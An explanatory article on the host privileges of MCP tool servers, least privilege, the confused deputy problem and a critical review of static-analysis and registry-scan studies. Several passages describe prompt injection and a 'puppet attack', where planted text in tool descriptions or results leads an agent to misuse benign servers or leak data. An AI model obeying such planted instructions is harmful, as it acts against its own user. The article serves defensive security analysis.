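# Host privileges of AI agent tool servers and least privilege in practice

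## What a tool server is and what it inherits from its machine

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a request, outputs a call for an action, receives the result and continues until it has an answer. The model only produces text, so it reaches files, databases and online services through tool servers, which are programs that offer functions an agent can call, such as reading a file or querying a database. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024.

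A tool server is an ordinary program. When a person starts one normally on a laptop, it can open the same files and reach the same network addresses as that person, whether its job is to manage a code repository or to report the weather. This conflicts with least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should get only the access its task needs. People disagree about how far developers and platforms follow the rule for tool servers, and about whether confining the servers would protect a user whose agent has started following someone else's instructions. The evidence on both questions is hard to interpret without knowing which program has which access.

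### One tool call, step by step

The client application is the program the user sees, such as Claude Code, Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It starts tool servers or connects to them, and it passes text to and from the model. MCP documents call this program the "host" and reserve "client" for a component inside it that keeps the connection to a single server. "Host" also commonly means the computer a program runs on, so "client application" is a less ambiguous name for the program, and "host machine" can keep its usual meaning.

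Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather tool as its example. After connecting, the client application can request the protocol versions and features that the server supports. It then requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, readable title, plain-language description and schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The weather tool requires a location and takes an optional choice of units. The client application gives the model a single list of the tools from all connected servers.

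Suppose the user now asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model picks the weather tool based on its description and writes a structured request with the tool's name and two arguments, the city and the units. The client application intercepts the request, finds the server that offers the tool and sends it a message. The server's code looks up the weather and returns the text "68°F, partly cloudy, light winds from the west." The client application adds this text to the conversation, and the model reads it and answers the user.

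Longer tasks repeat the cycle. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes documentation for source code using two servers, one for files and one for web pages. The model requests a source file, then a web page about a programming interface the code uses, and finally requests that the finished document be saved in a folder. The cycle ends when the model gives its final answer or when the agent program stops it, for instance after a timeout or too many calls.

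The client application controls whether a request goes forward, and it may ask the user first. The server process then performs the action with its own access, so the model never touches the machine directly. When the server opens a file, the operating system checks the permissions of the process and has no information about the conversation that led to the call.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that assigns roles, states that a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The client application is responsible for enforcing this. But these limits apply to protocol messages, and a server process can also read from the disk. According to the MCP project's debugging guide, Claude Desktop keeps logs, including message exchanges, in the user's own folders. Other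 programs running under the same account can ordinarily read those logs. Bühler and colleagues observe that MCP defines only messages and roles, and leaves safety to the applications and their engineers.

### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process that the client application starts on the user's machine. The two exchange messages through standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives every program. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes the typical local server as a package from npm or a Python package index that the client application launches on demand and that other computers cannot reach over the network. A local server usually serves one client application. A remote server runs elsewhere and usually serves many client applications, which reach it by HTTP. Sentry, a service that monitors software errors, runs a remote server on its own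 platform.

On ordinary desktop systems, a process normally runs under the same user account as the program that started it, whether or not the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is involved. A local server can therefore open the user's files, use the user's network connections and start other programs. MCP's *Security Best Practices* advises client applications to warn users that servers run with the same privileges as the client. It also recommends starting servers in a sandbox, which enforces limits on what a program can reach.

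Environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, are a partial exception. Developers often keep passwords and keys in them. Whether a local server inherits the process environment depends on the client application, though Padilla writes that local servers do inherit it. According to the debugging guide, a local server inherits only a limited subset of variables, which differs between platforms, and the user adds others in a configuration file. The official Python library does this in Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, which copies a short list of variables considered safe and merges in the configured ones.

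Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a different default. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists a setting that starts local servers with a safe baseline plus the configured values "instead of inheriting your shell environment". Unless someone turns it on, then, a local server receives the whole shell environment, including any keys in it. Even the Python code's stricter default filters only environment variables. The code also sets the command, its arguments and the working directory, but it doesn't limit access to files or the network, so the server can still read a filtered key if there is a copy in a file in the home folder.

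A remote server has its operator's access instead of the user's. It receives from the user's laptop only what the client application sends in a call, but it may hold a database password, credentials for other services and a position inside a company network. If it serves many users, a single process may have authority over all their data. Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that the protocol does not inherently carry the user's identity to the server, so a server with broad access may act without any information about who made the request. This is true of a server that requires no login, but one that requires an access token can identify the user from it, as the Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends. Padilla points out that the specification makes such authorization optional and that many servers leave it out.

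A tool server is called "local" because of where its process runs, but it can still affect other machines. For example, a local server with a key to a company's cloud account can delete data in a distant data centre.

### Least privilege and excess privilege

Jerome Saltzer stated the rule of least privilege in 1974, in an article on the time-sharing system Multics. Every program and every privileged user, he wrote, should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017). The following year Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included least privilege among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They reasoned that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely.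 Under another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, a system starts with no access and adds permissions, whereas an ordinary local server starts with access already granted.

The glossary of the 1975 paper defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and a domain as the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly. On a typical laptop, the principal is the user's account, and most programs that the user starts share its domain. This arrangement was designed to protect users from each other, so it does little to keep a weather program from accessing the same user's tax returns.

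Excess privilege is whatever a program has been granted and does not need. If a privilege is a pair made of an object and an operation, such as reading a particular file, and G is the set of privileges granted and N the set needed, then the excess is

E = G − N

that is, everything in G that is not also in N. A program satisfies least privilege when E is empty and G still contains all of N, since a program that lacks something it needs will fail.

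N is much the harder of the two sets to define. It depends first on what counts as the task. A file server that offers to read and write anywhere in a project needs access to the whole project for its advertised functions, but it needs only one file for the request "fix the typo in this file". The same access may therefore be no more than its functions require but far more than the request requires. N also depends on how finely permissions are divided. If a coarse scheme treats "network access" as a single permission, a server that needs to reach one address appears to need all of it. Any study's figure for the share of over-privileged servers depends on how the study defines the task and how finely it divides permissions.

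### A weather server on a developer's laptop

A server that fetches forecasts from one provider needs only its own code, the software that runs that code, access to one web address, and one key. A developer might add it to a client application on a laptop and start it in the usual way.

| Kind of access | What the weather server needs | What it can also reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Its own program files | The developer's documents and source code, login keys for other machines, saved cloud credentials and the configuration of other tool servers, often to change or delete as well as to read |
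| Network | The provider's address | Other internet addresses, machines on the company network, and databases or test services running on the laptop |
| Credentials | One weather key | Keys stored in readable files, and keys in the shell environment where the client application passes it on |
| Other programs | None | Programs the developer can start, including command-line tools already logged in to cloud or code-hosting accounts |

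The weather server is limited to what the developer's account can do, so it normally cannot open other users' private files or perform administrator functions without further authorization. A firewall may narrow its network access, and some operating systems require consent before a program opens certain folders. Running the server in a container, which gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine, would limit it more thoroughly, but the container has to be set up deliberately.

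The server returns forecasts equally well with or without the excess permissions, so daily use gives the developer no sign of them. Normal operation would reveal only the opposite mistake, a missing permission.

A key can itself grant more access than the tool server needs. Stealing a key that only retrieves forecasts adds little to what a thief could do, but the theft adds a lot if the key can also administer the account. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns against access tokens with wildcard scopes (a scope is a named permission attached to a token) because anyone who steals such a token can use it for unrelated tools and data.

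### The confused deputy

A program's access can also do harm when the program is working as designed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler in a system directory and let it write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

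The compiler had authority over the billing file, and the user did not. The compiler also had authority on behalf of the user, and when it opened a file it had no way to state which authority it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. If users must give the compiler a ticket for the output file, they cannot direct it to the billing file, because they have no ticket for that file.

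Least privilege would have been enough in Hardy's version, because a compiler allowed to write only its statistics file could not have damaged the billing file. In lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler has to update the billing file to record the processor time used. It therefore needs permission to write that file, so least privilege does not stop the same trick.

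An agent that reads untrusted text fits the description closely. It acts with its user's authority and takes directions from text, much of which comes from other people, including web pages, emails, bug reports, tool descriptions and tool results. The model receives all of it as language, alongside the user's request. Prompt injection means planting instructions in such text so that an agent follows them. Padilla traces several classes of MCP weakness to agents reading tool descriptions and retrieved data as trusted context before they write the arguments of a call. Anthropic warns in its guide to using MCP with Claude Code that servers which fetch external content can expose users to prompt injection.

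The agent is in a worse position than the compiler at Tymshare, where an outsider controlled one file name, because planted text can influence any call the agent makes to any connected server. The tool server then acts as a second deputy. In the protocol's weather example, the call contains the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and details of the client application, but no record of who wanted it made. A server would therefore receive the same message whether the user asked for a file or a sentence on a web page led the agent to request it.

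A subverted agent serves someone other than its user. Red Hat adds that a bad call can occur without an attacker, since a model may judge an action appropriate that the user never intended. An agent that makes this mistake is not subverted, but the server can distinguish its bad calls from legitimate ones no better than it can a subverted agent's.

MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a login design flaw in certain remote servers that act as go-betweens for an outside service. These servers present one shared identity to the service, so an attacker's client application can benefit from consent the user gave earlier. The guidance prescribes separate consent for each client application, but a server that fixes this flaw is still exposed to a subverted agent.

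### Malicious servers, flawed servers and subverted agents

A tool server can cause harm because it was designed to, because its code is flawed, or because the agent calling it misuses it. Studies often report all three as "MCP vulnerabilities", though they require different defences.

A malicious server contains code that someone wrote or altered to do harm. Bühler and colleagues reproduce an example that presents itself as a Google Maps server but sends its requests to an address other than Google's. Such a server can do harm even if the agent makes no mistake. It runs under the user's account as soon as the client application starts it, and it has access to everything in the right-hand column of the weather table. Confinement helps most against this kind of server. A malicious weather server that can read only its own files and contact only the forecast provider has very little to steal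 and nowhere useful to send it, but it can still return text for the agent to read.

A flawed server has an honest author but a mistake in its code, such as a missing check that lets a request name a file outside the permitted folder. An attacker may trigger the mistake over the network or through an agent that passes on the attacker's input. It can also be triggered by accident, and the MCP guidance lists bugs in legitimate servers among the possible causes of irrecoverable data loss. Until the code is fixed, the server's privileges determine how much damage the flaw can do.

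A benign server works as described in its documentation even when a subverted agent calls it. A file server returns a file and a mail server sends a message, so a code review will find no bug to patch. Removing excess privilege still helps because it limits what the agent can do through the server. But a general-purpose mail server needs to send messages to arbitrary recipients, and a subverted agent can use that to leak whatever it has read. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that their own access control system cannot prevent attacks that stay within the permissions a policy grants, a problem they call the "semantic gap" or "unauthorized misuse".

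How well confinement limits a subverted agent therefore depends on what access remains in N. The weather server keeps almost none, so an agent can do little with it beyond requesting forecasts. A mail server or a database server has to keep its most valuable access because it needs that access to work. An agent can also combine servers, reading a private document through one and sending it out through another, while each server stays within its own limits.

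The failures can also occur in a chain. In what Bühler and colleagues call a puppet attack, a tool description on one server leads the agent to misuse a second, benign server, for example by changing the address from which it fetches a page. The malicious server does not need to open any files, so sandboxing it would not stop the attack. Only limits on the agent or the benign server could. For the same reason, a count of coding flaws does not measure how often agents misuse servers without such flaws. Nor does an experiment that sandboxes a malicious server show what a subverted agent could do through a benign one.

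## Source-code studies of what tool servers use and need

Many tool servers are open source, so researchers can study them by static analysis, which means searching a program's code without running it, usually with software, for operations such as opening a file, contacting another machine or starting another program. Several groups have done this for hundreds or thousands of servers. Their papers are the main public evidence on N, the set of privileges that servers need, although most of them measure which privileges the code uses rather than needs.

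### Powerful functions in the code

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed 2,562 servers from MCP Market, a public directory. Their software parsed each server's own code, excluding third-party packages, to find calls to four groups of sensitive functions. Network functions open connections or look up addresses, and file functions read and write files. System functions start and manage other programs, change environment variables or read system configuration. Memory functions handle memory directly or load compiled libraries. One server can be counted in several groups.

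| Functions called | All 2,562 servers | Servers with 0–10 GitHub stars (1,837) | Servers with over 100 stars (221) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 (56%) | 59% | 54% |
| System | 1,237 (48%) | 45% | 75% |
| File | 613 (24%) | 20% | 56% |
| Memory | 25 (1%) | under 1% | 4% |

The last two columns contradict one of the paper's conclusions. Li and colleagues write that less popular servers use dangerous functions more, because servers with at most 10 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the rows of their table add up to 2,562, the number of servers, and its columns add up to the server counts for each kind of function. The table therefore counts servers, and 1,837 is the number of servers in the sample with at most 10 stars. As shares, the same data show system and file functions more often in popular servers. This may just be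 because popular projects have more code, which gives a search more chances to find a match.

Searching for function names also produces errors. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) acknowledge in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* that their pattern-matching scanner can flag harmless code and miss indirect calls. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, it detected the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not yet analyse. Li and colleagues did parse JavaScript, but their count of network use may still be too low, because a server can reach the internet through a vendor's library without calling a basic network function itself.

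*An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traced the code more closely on a smaller sample. The researchers collected 1,609 servers with more than 20 stars and examined a random 200. They traced which outside functions could be reached from the code behind each tool, so unused scripts elsewhere in the project would not count. A language model identified the calls that involved privileges, and the researchers reviewed its choices. The 200 servers contained 2,923 tools in total and made an average of 40.74 privileged calls per server.

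The average of about 40 calls per server (8,148 calls across 200 servers) is not a count of permissions, because a server that queries one search service from ten places makes ten calls with a single permission. One Amazon Web Services (AWS) server with more than 400 tools makes over 2,000 of the calls, and without it the average falls to about 31. The number of calls is also a poor guide to how much access a server has, because one call that runs any command an agent supplies gives more access than a hundred calls that fetch public web pages. In this sample, 40% of the calls fetched public internet content, 24% read data from remote services or databases, 11% ran commands or handled local files, and 11% changed remote data.

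Zhang and colleagues suggest that a tool should ideally make one privileged call, because it should have one function. The average was 2.79 calls, which they take as a sign that many tools may violate least privilege. But one function can require more than one call. A tool that reschedules a meeting, for example, may have to read the calendar before changing it.

### Why use is not excess

A search server has to use the network, so network access is part of N. The same reasoning applies to some servers that Li and colleagues present as security risks. They cite a Twitter server that can post and a blog-publishing server that runs Git commands and copies files, but these are the jobs the two servers advertise. Flaws in that code could still be dangerous, and limiting which files the blog server can copy would help, but these functions alone do not show that either server has unnecessary access.

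The study by Li and colleagues shows how common certain operations are in MCP applications, which helps in deciding what a permission system would have to cover. It did not compare the functions a server called with the functions its task required. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that MCP applications "frequently operate with excessive privileges", and the AgentBound paper by Bühler and colleagues cites them as reporting widespread over-privilege.

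Other evidence suggests that most network use is necessary. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official servers, 89% of which relied at least partly on an existing web API, an interface through which programs use an online service. Of their tools, 92% did little more than pass requests to such an API. Few tools exist mainly to run commands or handle files. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a classification of tools by main function put 5.0% under terminal execution and 6.1% under file access. The share of servers that need such access can be much higher, because a server needs a permission if any of its tools does, and it may also need file access to read its own settings.

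### AgentBound's estimate of need

Bühler and colleagues tried to infer what each server requires, and theirs is the best available estimate. In AgentBound, their access control system, every server has a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access it needs. They call each kind a "capability", meaning a named permission, such as reading files, rather than the unforgeable ticket that Hardy recommended.

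The researchers built the list of capabilities from published uses of AI agents. A literature search returned 23 papers, and they discarded 12 on non-technical subjects. From the other 11 they extracted 16 uses, including tutoring, fraud detection and route planning. They broke each use down into technical actions and matched those to permissions in Android, the phone operating system. For example, they matched retrieving a web page to internet access.

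They then compared the result with the permission system of macOS, because tool servers mostly run on desktop computers. They removed permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged similar ones, such as precise and approximate location. Finally, they added the clipboard, environment variables and control of other processes, which desktop programs require but which had not come from the 16 uses. The published list has 18 entries.

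The researchers took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory that listed about 6,000 in September 2025, and obtained usable code for 296. For each server, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and wrote five draft manifests, giving a reason for every capability. The larger GPT-5, which had access to the same code, then merged the drafts into a final manifest. The software rejected any capability that was not on the list. In the manifests that developers later accepted, merging had mostly removed unnecessary capabilities from the drafts.

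| Capability | Servers that need it | Servers that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing network access | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Reading files | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| Writing files | 49.3% | 50.7% |

Running commands, managing processes and using devices such as the camera appeared only in a small minority of manifests.

These percentages depend partly on how the list is worded. Bühler and colleagues had the models repeat the exercise on the same 296 servers with Android's own permissions. The share of servers that needed to read files fell from 74.1% to 50.3%, and the share that needed the network rose from 83.1% to 90.5%. Android defines storage access differently, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers treat the comparison as evidence that their list is complete, but the 24-point difference on the same code also means that "three quarters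 of servers need to read files" is a rough estimate.

### How accurate the manifests are

The paper's abstract gives the manifests' accuracy as 80.9%. To measure it, the researchers posted the manifests for 96 of the servers on the projects' GitHub pages and asked the developers whether they were correct and complete. Developers accepted 17 (17.7%), rejected 4 (4.2%) and were still discussing another 4 (4.2%). The other 71 (74%) received no answer.

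Seventeen acceptances out of 21 decisions is 80.95%, so the headline figure seems to be based on 21 replies. A random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 92%, and this sample was not random because developers chose whether to reply. Counting the four manifests under discussion as not accepted would lower the figure to 68%.

The paper also reports 100% recall, meaning that no developer named a missing capability. Some approvals were very short, such as "It's accurate, thanks", and may not have involved a careful check. One developer objected that a server did not need to read files at all because it only used web APIs. Another wanted access to environment variables limited to those the server used, a restriction that AgentBound defers until the server runs.

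As a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. Each took 24 and spent about 20 minutes per server, so only one person reviewed each server. Each manifest entry marks one capability as needed or not needed by that server. The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.5%. That total works out to 17 capabilities per server instead of the 18 on the list, perhaps because the researchers counted writing and deleting files as one.

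The 96.5% is less impressive than it looks because most servers do not need most capabilities. Very few use Bluetooth or a microphone, for example, so a manifest that leaves them out usually gets those entries right. A program that ignored the code and gave every server the same three capabilities (network access, reading environment variables and reading files) could match up to 93% of the entries, if the shares in the table above also held for these 48 servers.

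On the stricter test of whether a whole manifest is right, 28 of the 48 (58%) matched the handwritten version exactly, and 14 more differed by a single capability. The 29 mismatched entries were 23 capabilities that the models left out and 6 that they added. This does not fit the reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 if those figures pool all 48 servers, because more omissions than additions should make recall lower than precision. If the handwritten manifests are right, the table slightly understates what servers need.

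The manifests are therefore good enough to show which needs are common and which are rare. They are less reliable for an individual server, where one omission can stop a tool from working.

### Why the studies disagree about system access

Li and colleagues' 2025 study found system functions in 48% of servers, whereas only a small minority of AgentBound's manifests include running commands, mainly because the two use different categories. The study's system group combines starting other programs with environment settings and system configuration. AgentBound has separate entries for reading environment variables, setting them, running commands and managing processes. A server that only adjusts its environment settings could therefore count as using system functions in the study but need no permission to run commands under AgentBound. The study does not break down the 1,237 servers in its system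 group, so it is unknown how much of the difference this explains.

The studies also use different methods. A search for function calls can pick up scripts that developers use only to build or test the server, while the models that wrote AgentBound's manifests had to identify what the server itself required.

Popularity does not explain the disagreement over system functions. All the AgentBound servers had at least 59 stars. In the 2025 data, the share of servers with system functions rises to 75% among those with over 100 stars, so comparing only popular servers makes the disagreement larger. Popularity does help explain the results on files, where the 2025 share rises from 24% overall to 56% among those popular servers, closer to AgentBound's 74%.

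### Access outside a server's stated purpose

Two studies come closer to measuring excess privilege by comparing what a server is for with what it does. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, used a language model to classify 4,806 servers by purpose and to flag tools that handle files. They found 787 servers (16.4%) that handled files although file management was not among their stated purposes. They call this a coarse screening signal. For example, it would include a server that gives an agent a memory, even though such a server has a good reason to save notes to disk. They had no independently labelled set of servers to test the signal's accuracy.

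Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools from 2,056 Python servers. Their system flagged 1,907 tools (11%) as inconsistent, and in a manual check of 400 tools, 96% of the reported inconsistencies were real. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code could do, which has no bearing on privilege. About a quarter of the cases, just under 3% of all the tools examined, mainly involved side effects that the description left out. For example, one tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service, so a user who relied on the description would have no reason to allow the tool network access.

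Both studies can detect only access that a server uses. Neither would flag a weather server that never opens the user's documents, even if it ran under an account that could open all of them.

### The missing record of what servers receive

Measuring excess privilege directly requires a record of the privileges granted (G), which programs on cloud platforms often have. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 applications built from AWS Lambda functions, small programs that run on Amazon's cloud under written permission policies. They inferred the necessary permissions (N) from the code and subtracted them from those in the policy to get the excess (E = G − N).

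The applications had 418.75 permissions on average but needed only 1.55. Only 47.7% had more than they needed, so much of the average comes from policies with wildcards, which can grant every operation of a service. One task-management application gave five functions the same six database permissions, although each needed just one.

None of the tool server studies had such a record. A server's code does not determine which account runs it, which folders its container exposes or what its access key permits. The same server may have access to one read-only folder on one machine and to a developer's entire account on another.

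For a local server started in the ordinary way, however, G is roughly everything the user can reach. AgentBound's figures imply that about half of popular servers could change the user's files although they don't need to write any, and about a quarter could read the user's files although they don't need to read any. The remaining servers have excess privilege too, because a server that needs to write one log file can usually also overwrite the user's source code. This inference rests on a default setting and an estimate of need, so it does not show how many people run their servers that way.

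The estimate of need may also be going out of date. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. Such a tool needs very broad access, so it may have little excess privilege to remove, and a subverted agent can do more harm through it.

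## Scans of whole registries and how often the scanners are wrong

A registry is a public directory where people find and install tool servers. Anyone can publish a server in the main registries, so researchers and security companies have scanned whole registries for insecure code. These scans cover many more servers than AgentBound's 296, but nobody can read the code of thousands of projects, so the results depend on the scanning software's accuracy. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the official MCP registry, measured the scanner's errors separately for each kind of weakness, and found that the raw count for one kind was six times too high.

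### How the census worked

In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the entire registry, which contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. About four fifths of the servers (17,190) had a usable GitHub address for their source code. Some of those addresses no longer led to any code, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers, two thirds of the registry. The software fetched up to 40 files per project, prioritizing those that launch the server or handle tool calls and skipping tests and demonstrations.

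A scanner then searched the files for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. The patterns exclude some harmless matches, such as comments, but they cannot trace a value through a program. For example, they can find a line that builds a command from a variable, but not whether an outsider can control that variable. The scanner reported 4,719 findings in 2,183 servers, which were 15.2% of the servers with code.

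One person then checked 414 items by hand. Of these, 294 were findings, 42 from each of seven classes, with at most one per server. The eighth class had no findings. The rater followed written rules and counted a finding as false if the code did not show whether it was correct. The other 120 items were files in which the scanner had found nothing, and Kraishan used them to estimate what it missed.

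### Correcting for false alarms

Scanner precision is the share of a scanner's findings that prove real when a person checks them. It was 56% overall (165 of 294) but ranged from 17% to 93% between classes, so Kraishan corrected each class separately:

corrected prevalence = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision

The scanner flagged 152 of the 14,353 servers (1.06%) for command injection, a flaw that lets outside input become part of a command the server runs. Only 7 of the 42 findings checked were real, a precision of about 0.17, so the corrected prevalence is 1.06% × 0.17 = 0.18%, or about 25 servers.

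| Weakness | Servers flagged | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure (accepting network requests without proper access checks) | 1,373 | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency (not fixing the version of an outside package) | 425 | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch (retrieving an address without checking it) | 191 | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
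| Over-broad authority | 127 | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough (forwarding a caller's access token to another service) | 98 | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description) | 0 | 0% | – | – |

Unauthenticated exposure falls only from 9.57% to 6.83% after the correction because the patterns that detect it match a few recognisable settings, such as disabled authentication. Command injection and over-broad authority depend on what the program later does with a value, which a text pattern cannot detect. Command injection drops from the fourth most common of the seven weaknesses to the rarest.

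Kraishan rates four classes of weakness as high severity: unauthenticated exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning. The scanner flagged 1,599 servers (11.1%) for at least one of them. The corrected figures for the three classes with findings add up to 7.55%. Few servers had weaknesses in more than one class, so Kraishan estimates that roughly 7.6% of servers have a high-severity weakness. This estimate excludes over-broad authority, which Kraishan rates as medium severity.

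A sample of 42 findings per class leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for command injection runs from 0.09% to 0.32%, but even its upper end is less than a third of the raw figure.

### What the correction leaves out

Kraishan had only one rater, so could not measure how often two raters would agree. This gap matters most for classes such as over-broad authority, where the rater had to judge how much access was too much.

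The formula also removes false alarms without adding the weaknesses that the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds. Of the 120 unflagged files checked, 2 contained a real problem, both token passthrough. Kraishan considers the misses few, but the scanner left at least 244,000 files unflagged. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of those files would contain a missed problem, nearly as many as the scanner's 4,719 findings. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but token passthrough could be much more common than 0.54%.

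The scan found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, so openly worded hidden instructions are very rare in the registry, with an upper bound of about 0.03% of servers. The scan's patterns would not catch disguised instructions.

A third of the registry had no code to scan, and closed-source servers may differ from open ones. Kraishan also did not run any servers, so the census cannot show whether a weakness is reachable in practice. Padilla approached that question by testing live servers. The registry is also growing quickly. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol*, an online adoption tracker, reported 64,935 servers on 15 November 2026, three times the August total if both counts use the same method.

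### Errors in other scanners

Kraishan's overall precision of 56% is not unusually low. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct tool servers and got more than 37,000 of them running so they could be tested. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Results were also inconsistent between scanners.

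Scanning with a language model can produce even more false alarms. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes an agent built on Google's Gemini that read the code of more than 19,000 server projects for the security company TrendAI. It reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass meant to remove obvious errors still left over 15,000. The researchers gave a random 2,287 of these to another agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. The researchers then checked those by hand and confirmed 93, which is 21% of the 438 and 4.1% of the sample, although nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the Claude agent rejected.

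Oliveira and Fiser then apply the 4.1% to the 19,000 projects to estimate that about 770 are vulnerable. But 4.1% is a share of reports, and a project can have several reports or none. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 reports gives about 610 vulnerabilities, which would be in fewer than 610 projects, since the 93 confirmed cases came from only 68 projects.

Scanners also differ in which listings they flag as dangerous. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on a registry of agent skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do, not tool servers. Of 61,990 listings, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. Some variation is expected because the scanners inspect different features, but it means that an operator's choice of scanner largely determines which listings look unsafe.

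Precision does not measure the problems a scanner misses, which can be just as serious. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a test of Cisco's MCP scanner, which inspects the list of tools a server advertises. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the agent sessions that involved a tampered server and 16.3% of the normal ones, so its alerts were useless for telling the two apart. It never examined the server's code, so it could not detect changes made only there.

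### Why published rates differ

Four earlier studies give very different impressions of how insecure tool servers are. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for general software vulnerabilities. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) looked for flaws in the code of individual tools. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) counted servers whose code might call sensitive interfaces. A study by Golan Yosef of the security company Pynt, summarised in the article *MCP Poses Security Risks*, counted servers with powerful functions.

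| Study | Servers behind the percentage | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 with at least ten GitHub stars | A vulnerability flagged by a general code checker | 7.2% |
| Li and Gao | Entries in four registries from which software could extract tools | A flagged flaw in a tool's code | 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the registry |
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 from six registries | Code that may call a sensitive interface | 11.2% |
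| Pynt | Over 280 popular servers | A sensitive function, such as running code, opening files or calling an API | 72% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the official registry | A high-severity weakness, after correction | about 7.6% |

The scanner flagged 42 of 583 servers, or 7.2%. That percentage often appears next to the number 1,899, including in the abstract of the paper by Hasan and colleagues and in Kraishan's discussion of it. The researchers collected 1,899 servers but dropped those with fewer than ten stars before scanning.

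This 7.2% is close to Kraishan's 7.6%, but the two figures describe mostly different problems. Half the servers that Hasan and colleagues counted had exposed credentials, such as a key written into the code. Kraishan does not rate insecure handling of secrets as high severity, and most of the 7.6% is unauthenticated exposure. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication as a vulnerability, because most tool servers lack it.

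Hasan and colleagues also report that 5.5% of servers showed signs of tool poisoning, whereas Kraishan found none. The 5.5% comes from a different scanner, which flagged four of the 73 servers the researchers managed to run it on. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Kraishan's patterns may have missed cases that this scanner could recognise, or the four alerts may have been false.

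Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries and scanned those in four, where they found 833 vulnerable servers. The 833 figure is the sum of the four registries' counts, so it may include some servers more than once. Guo and colleagues found that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one registry.

The scanner used by Li and Gao was much more precise than Kraishan's. They checked 41 flagged servers by hand, and 37 (90%) had a real flaw, in which a tool passed unchecked input to a dangerous operation. Their software excluded unrelated scripts by first locating the tools in each project and then testing whether a flagged flaw lay in the tools' own code.

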